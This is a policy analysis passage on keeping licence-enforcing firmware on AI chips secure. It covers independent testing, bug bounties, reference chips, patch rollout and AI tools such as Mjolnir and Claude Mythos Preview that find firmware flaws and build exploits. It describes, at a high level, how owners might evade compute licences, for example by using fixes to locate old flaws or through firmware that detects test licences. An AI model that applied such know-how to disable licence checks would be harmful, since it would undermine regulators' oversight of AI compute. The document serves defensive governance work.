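Inspections, licence records and attestation are all ways to find chips that have already escaped the rule. A regulator can also look for the flaw itself, which requires nothing from users' chips and doesn't reduce their owners' privacy. Outsiders can test the firmware before release. The regulator can pay people who report flaws, require makers to pass on the reports they receive, and keep some chips of its own to test after every update.

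### Testing before release

Petrie wants every firmware version tested thoroughly before release, because an old version with a valid signature can remain usable for years. He would have auditors and researchers with no ties to chip makers do the testing, since chip makers may care more about keeping costs down and not disturbing their customers. Even a basic test would have caught Nvidia's March 2021 driver, which lacked much of the mining limiter.

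CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a larger programme. The Commerce Department would vary export licences by region according to the chip's security features, so that makers could try a new mechanism in regions where buyers are less hostile. The government's cybersecurity agency would set up red-teaming (hiring people to attack the chips) and rewards for reported flaws. As a first step, CNAS suggests a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. The prize could start before any chip enforces a licence, and it would give the regulator some evidence of how hard the chips are to break, which years without reports from the chips would not provide.

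### Rewards for reported flaws

The best-documented hardware reward scheme ran from July to October 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited outsiders to attack experimental processors designed to resist software attacks. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on it, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). Only ten attacks succeeded, and DARPA verified three fixes. PortSwigger, a security company, reported that seven of the ten flaws were critical and that most of those seven came from interactions between parts of the system. Testing only the licence check could miss such flaws.

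Each success took about 1,300 hours of work, or $162,500 of labour per flaw at an assumed $125 an hour. *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced Nvidia's public reward scheme in July 2025. Nvidia says the scheme pays between $150 and $15,000. It may not cover chip firmware, since a copy of its scope in *NVIDIA Public Bug Bounty* lists eleven targets, mostly software and developer tools, and no firmware.

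A reward for reporting flaws cannot match what a company would pay to unlock $300 million worth of chips. But it gives honest researchers a reason to look in the same places, which raises the chance that one of them finds and reports a flaw someone else is secretly using. The regulator may not hear about the flaw promptly, because Nvidia forbids participants in its reward program to publish or share their findings without its written permission, so Nvidia decides who else learns of it.

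### A duty on makers to report

A law could require makers to tell the regulator as soon as they receive a report of a flaw. Makers in one large disclosure programme typically take three to four months to fix a flaw, so the regulator would learn of it that much earlier than if they waited until it was fixed. But the regulator would then hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which attackers would have a strong reason to steal.

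It would be hard to define what makers must report. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that searches security firmware for flaws, and asked maintainers of that firmware to judge its findings. The maintainers agreed on about half of the 56 findings that more than one of them judged, which is no better than chance. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could use the flaw on its own, the other to whether a required safeguard was missing. A duty to report only "serious" flaws would leave a maker a lot of room to say nothing. Requiring it to pass on every report about the licence check, the start-up code, the rollback counter or the keys would leave less room, but would not stop a maker willing to lie, as Volkswagen was.

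### Reference chips

Reference chips are chips that the regulator owns and tests after every firmware update. None of the chip proposals describes a laboratory for this testing in detail, so what follows is an inference from how offline licensing works.

The regulator can sign short test licences, so it doesn't have to wait six days for one to run out. A licence for 10^12 clock cycles would last a little over eight minutes at two billion cycles a second. The laboratory would install the update, load the short licence and check whether the chip stops on time. It would also try a used licence, another chip's licence and one with a bad signature. If an official release left out the licence check, these tests would reveal the omission the same day.

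A dishonest maker could write firmware that recognises an eight-minute licence as a test, so the regulator should also let some ordinary licences run for their full six days. It should buy the chips from ordinary dealers and update them through the same channel as other customers. It would need several chips of each design, because owners' chips have rollback counters at different values and a counter can only go up. Each test licence also uses up a bit of one-way storage, so a reference chip with 50 spare bits could accept only 50 licences before the laboratory had to buy another.

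Reference chips do not reveal a secret exploit that someone is using elsewhere, because nobody has used it on them. Once an exploit is public, however, the laboratory can use the chips to find out within hours or days which designs and firmware versions it affects.

| Check | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Mistakes in the firmware, before they reach any chip | Flaws the testers overlook, stolen keys |
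| Rewards | Flaws found by people who would rather report than use or sell them | Flaws worth more to their finder than the reward |
| Duty on makers to report | Flaws the maker knows about | Flaws the maker does not know about or conceals |
| Reference chips | Faulty or deceptive official updates, usually within days | Secret exploits, stolen keys, hardware tampering on owners' chips |

### What AI has found in security firmware

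*Mjolnir* provides the 2026 evidence closest to AI chips. It describes a tool that uses AI agents to find flaws in roots of trust, the components that check a chip's firmware at start-up and sign its attestations. The targets included Caliptra and OpenTitan, the two open-source designs that the flexHEG proposal recommends. Some agents read the code alongside a short account of what the project has to protect, one tries to refute each finding, and another writes a test that reproduces the flaw.

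The maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, though some of the 37 from repeated scans of one target may be duplicates. The other 27 came from scanning five targets once each, which cost $407 in total, or about $15 a bug. That is low, but it is not the cost of finding a way to unlock a chip, because MacDonald and colleagues counted missing safeguards as well as usable flaws and ran their tests on simulated hardware.

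The tool also missed half of the 34 bugs in a test set, all of which Caliptra's developers had fixed after the AI models' training data ended. Gemini 4 Argon found 17, and the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash found ten of those 17. Many of the ordinary security bugs that both models missed depended on outside specifications or on how the hardware behaves across restarts. An offline licence also depends on that behaviour, because a restart must erase any unused allowance without making a used licence valid again.

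The agents had the source code, which Nvidia's customers do not have for its firmware. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes work on small firmware images from real products. Agents helped find new flaws in them, but people had to make the agents validate their findings. Simply asking an agent for the flaws mostly produced guesses. Agents did better when they could first identify and study open-source code inside the image, so a chip that reuses public code gives attackers some of the maker's advantage.

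### Claude Mythos Preview

A class break usually requires finding a flaw and then building a reliable way to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, assesses these steps separately. On about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well models build exploits, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

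Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given selected organisations the model to secure their own software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in free use, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model rather than more searching. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already scanned. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the idea that Mythos finds more flaws than other models.

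These benchmarks cover targets such as browsers, operating systems, websites and simulated networks, but not data-centre chip firmware. However, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge certificates. A similar flaw in a chip's signature check could let owners write their own licences without stealing a key.

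Restricting the strongest models only delays the spread of their capabilities. *SoK* cites Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with GLM 5.3, a model released four months later that anyone can download. GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. A regulator should assume that any well-funded chip owner has tools of this quality.

### Who gains from the same tools

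The maker can search for flaws first, because it has the source code, the design documents and a working test system, and it can scan a release before anyone else has a copy. Three projects already run the *Mjolnir* tool automatically on proposed changes, and they scanned more than 800 changes in four months. Flaws in the circuits can be fixed cheaply only before the chip is made. A $146 scan of OpenTitan's hardware design found five confirmed bugs, which would be permanent in any chip made from that design.

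Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them, and that depends on who owns the code. *SoK* finds that outside maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of the issues reported to them in bulk, while three companies that scanned their own code shipped many times more fixes than before. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that after almost five months, Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 fixes from 26,153 findings, though Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. A chip maker can fix its own firmware quickly, but it may have to wait for volunteers to fix a shared open-source component.

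Attackers gain an advantage once a fix is released, because they can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was. *SoK* reports that Mythos Preview built browser exploits from public fixes within hours. In ordinary software, the maker and the user both want the fix installed before that happens. An owner who wants to escape a licence rule would rather keep the old version and use the fix to find its flaw. AI therefore helps the maker most before release, and helps a dishonest owner most from the release of a fix until the chip can no longer load the old firmware.

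### The recovery sequence

Once someone has found a class break, the regulator and the maker can restore the rule in five steps.

1. **Confirm the flaw.** The regulator's laboratory reproduces it on reference chips and lists the designs and firmware versions it affects. In the meantime the regulator can issue shorter licences, so that owners have to come back sooner.
2. **Issue a fix.** This took two weeks on average for the serious bugs that Mythos Preview found and maintainers patched, according to Anthropic. The fix needs testing too. *SoK* cites research in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.
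3. **Raise the rollback counter.** This closes the way back to the flawed version. Since nobody can undo it, the maker should first try the fix on a small part of the fleet.
4. **Refuse licences to unpatched chips.** The regulator can ask each chip to attest to its counter value. It could also put a new public key in the fixed firmware and sign all new licences with the matching private key, which is an inference from Petrie's design. Old firmware would reject those licences, so unpatched chips would stop when their allowance ran out, and no chip would have to report which version it runs.
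5. **Withdraw compromised keys.** If the regulator's licence key has leaked, the same change of key makes forged licences useless on updated chips. If the maker's signing key has leaked, chips must stop trusting it, and Nvidia's product brief for the H100 does list key revocation. If one chip's attestation key has leaked, the regulator can strike it from the list, but that chip can then no longer identify itself remotely.

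These steps may not affect a chip whose rule is already disabled. It doesn't need a new licence, and its counter goes up only if its owner installs the new firmware. Withdrawing a key does nothing to a chip that has stopped checking signatures or never receives the withdrawal. The steps keep the break from spreading to more chips, but for chips already broken, someone has to visit the site and reload the firmware or remove the chips.

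The maker cannot patch a flaw in a chip's circuits or permanent start-up code, though it may be able to write firmware that makes the flaw harder to reach. If it can't, the regulator has to rely on inspections until the flawed chips wear out or someone replaces them.

### How quickly owners install fixes

Nobody appears to have published adoption figures for data-centre chip firmware. The nearest figures are for ordinary software, and *SoK* collects several. In one study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, half had the fix after 27 days when updates installed silently, and after 41 days when people had to install them. In businesses, a fix for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

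If the unpatched share of a chip fleet halved every 27 days, 68% of the chips would still be vulnerable after 15 days, and reaching 90% adoption would take about 90 days. With a halving time of 41 days, it would take about 136 days. Chip firmware updates could spread faster than this because a few large companies own most of the chips and manage them centrally. But adoption could also be slowed by long training runs, which owners may have to interrupt to restart the chips, and by air-gapped sites, where staff have to carry the update in by hand.

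These figures describe owners who are willing to update. They show how long many chips would remain vulnerable to a published exploit, including any that thieves or smugglers acquire, but they are little evidence about a company that deliberately avoids the fix.

### Stopping chips that miss an update

CNAS proposes a security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. Users would then have to install each fix. A chip with no outside connection can't check for newer firmware, so in an offline scheme the licence has to enforce the deadline for updating, for example through the change of signing key in step 4.

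A strict update deadline would harm lawful users. If 10% of a fleet of 10 million chips had not updated after 90 days, the deadline would stop a million chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $48 million a day, and some of those chips might be running hospital systems or other services that people depend on. The threat of a shutdown would make many owners update sooner, but some sites might still miss the deadline because the update failed or didn't work with their other software.

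A lost connection could have the same effect as a missed update. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. Licence length is an awkward compromise. A six-day licence stops an unpatched chip within a week, but it also leaves less than a week to repair a broken licensing service. A five-week licence is much safer for users but leaves the flaw open for nearly six times as long.

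The update channel also becomes a target. An attacker who controlled both the channel and the maker's signing key could load any firmware onto every chip that accepted the update. An attacker could also shut down a rival's data centres by blocking updates for long enough, and foreign customers may fear that the American government would do the same in a dispute. Petrie explicitly aims to ensure that nobody can use his off-switches to block lawful work, leak data or alter computations. Requiring several independent parties to approve each update would help, but would slow the response in an emergency.

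Stopping unpatched chips also puts the whole burden on owners whose chips still obey the rule, since a chip with a disabled licence check keeps running. It makes sense when an exploit is public and many owners could still adopt it, but it achieves almost nothing against one company with a private method. A regulator could therefore reserve hard deadlines for published breaks. For other flaws, it could give unpatched chips a few shorter licences before refusing to license them.
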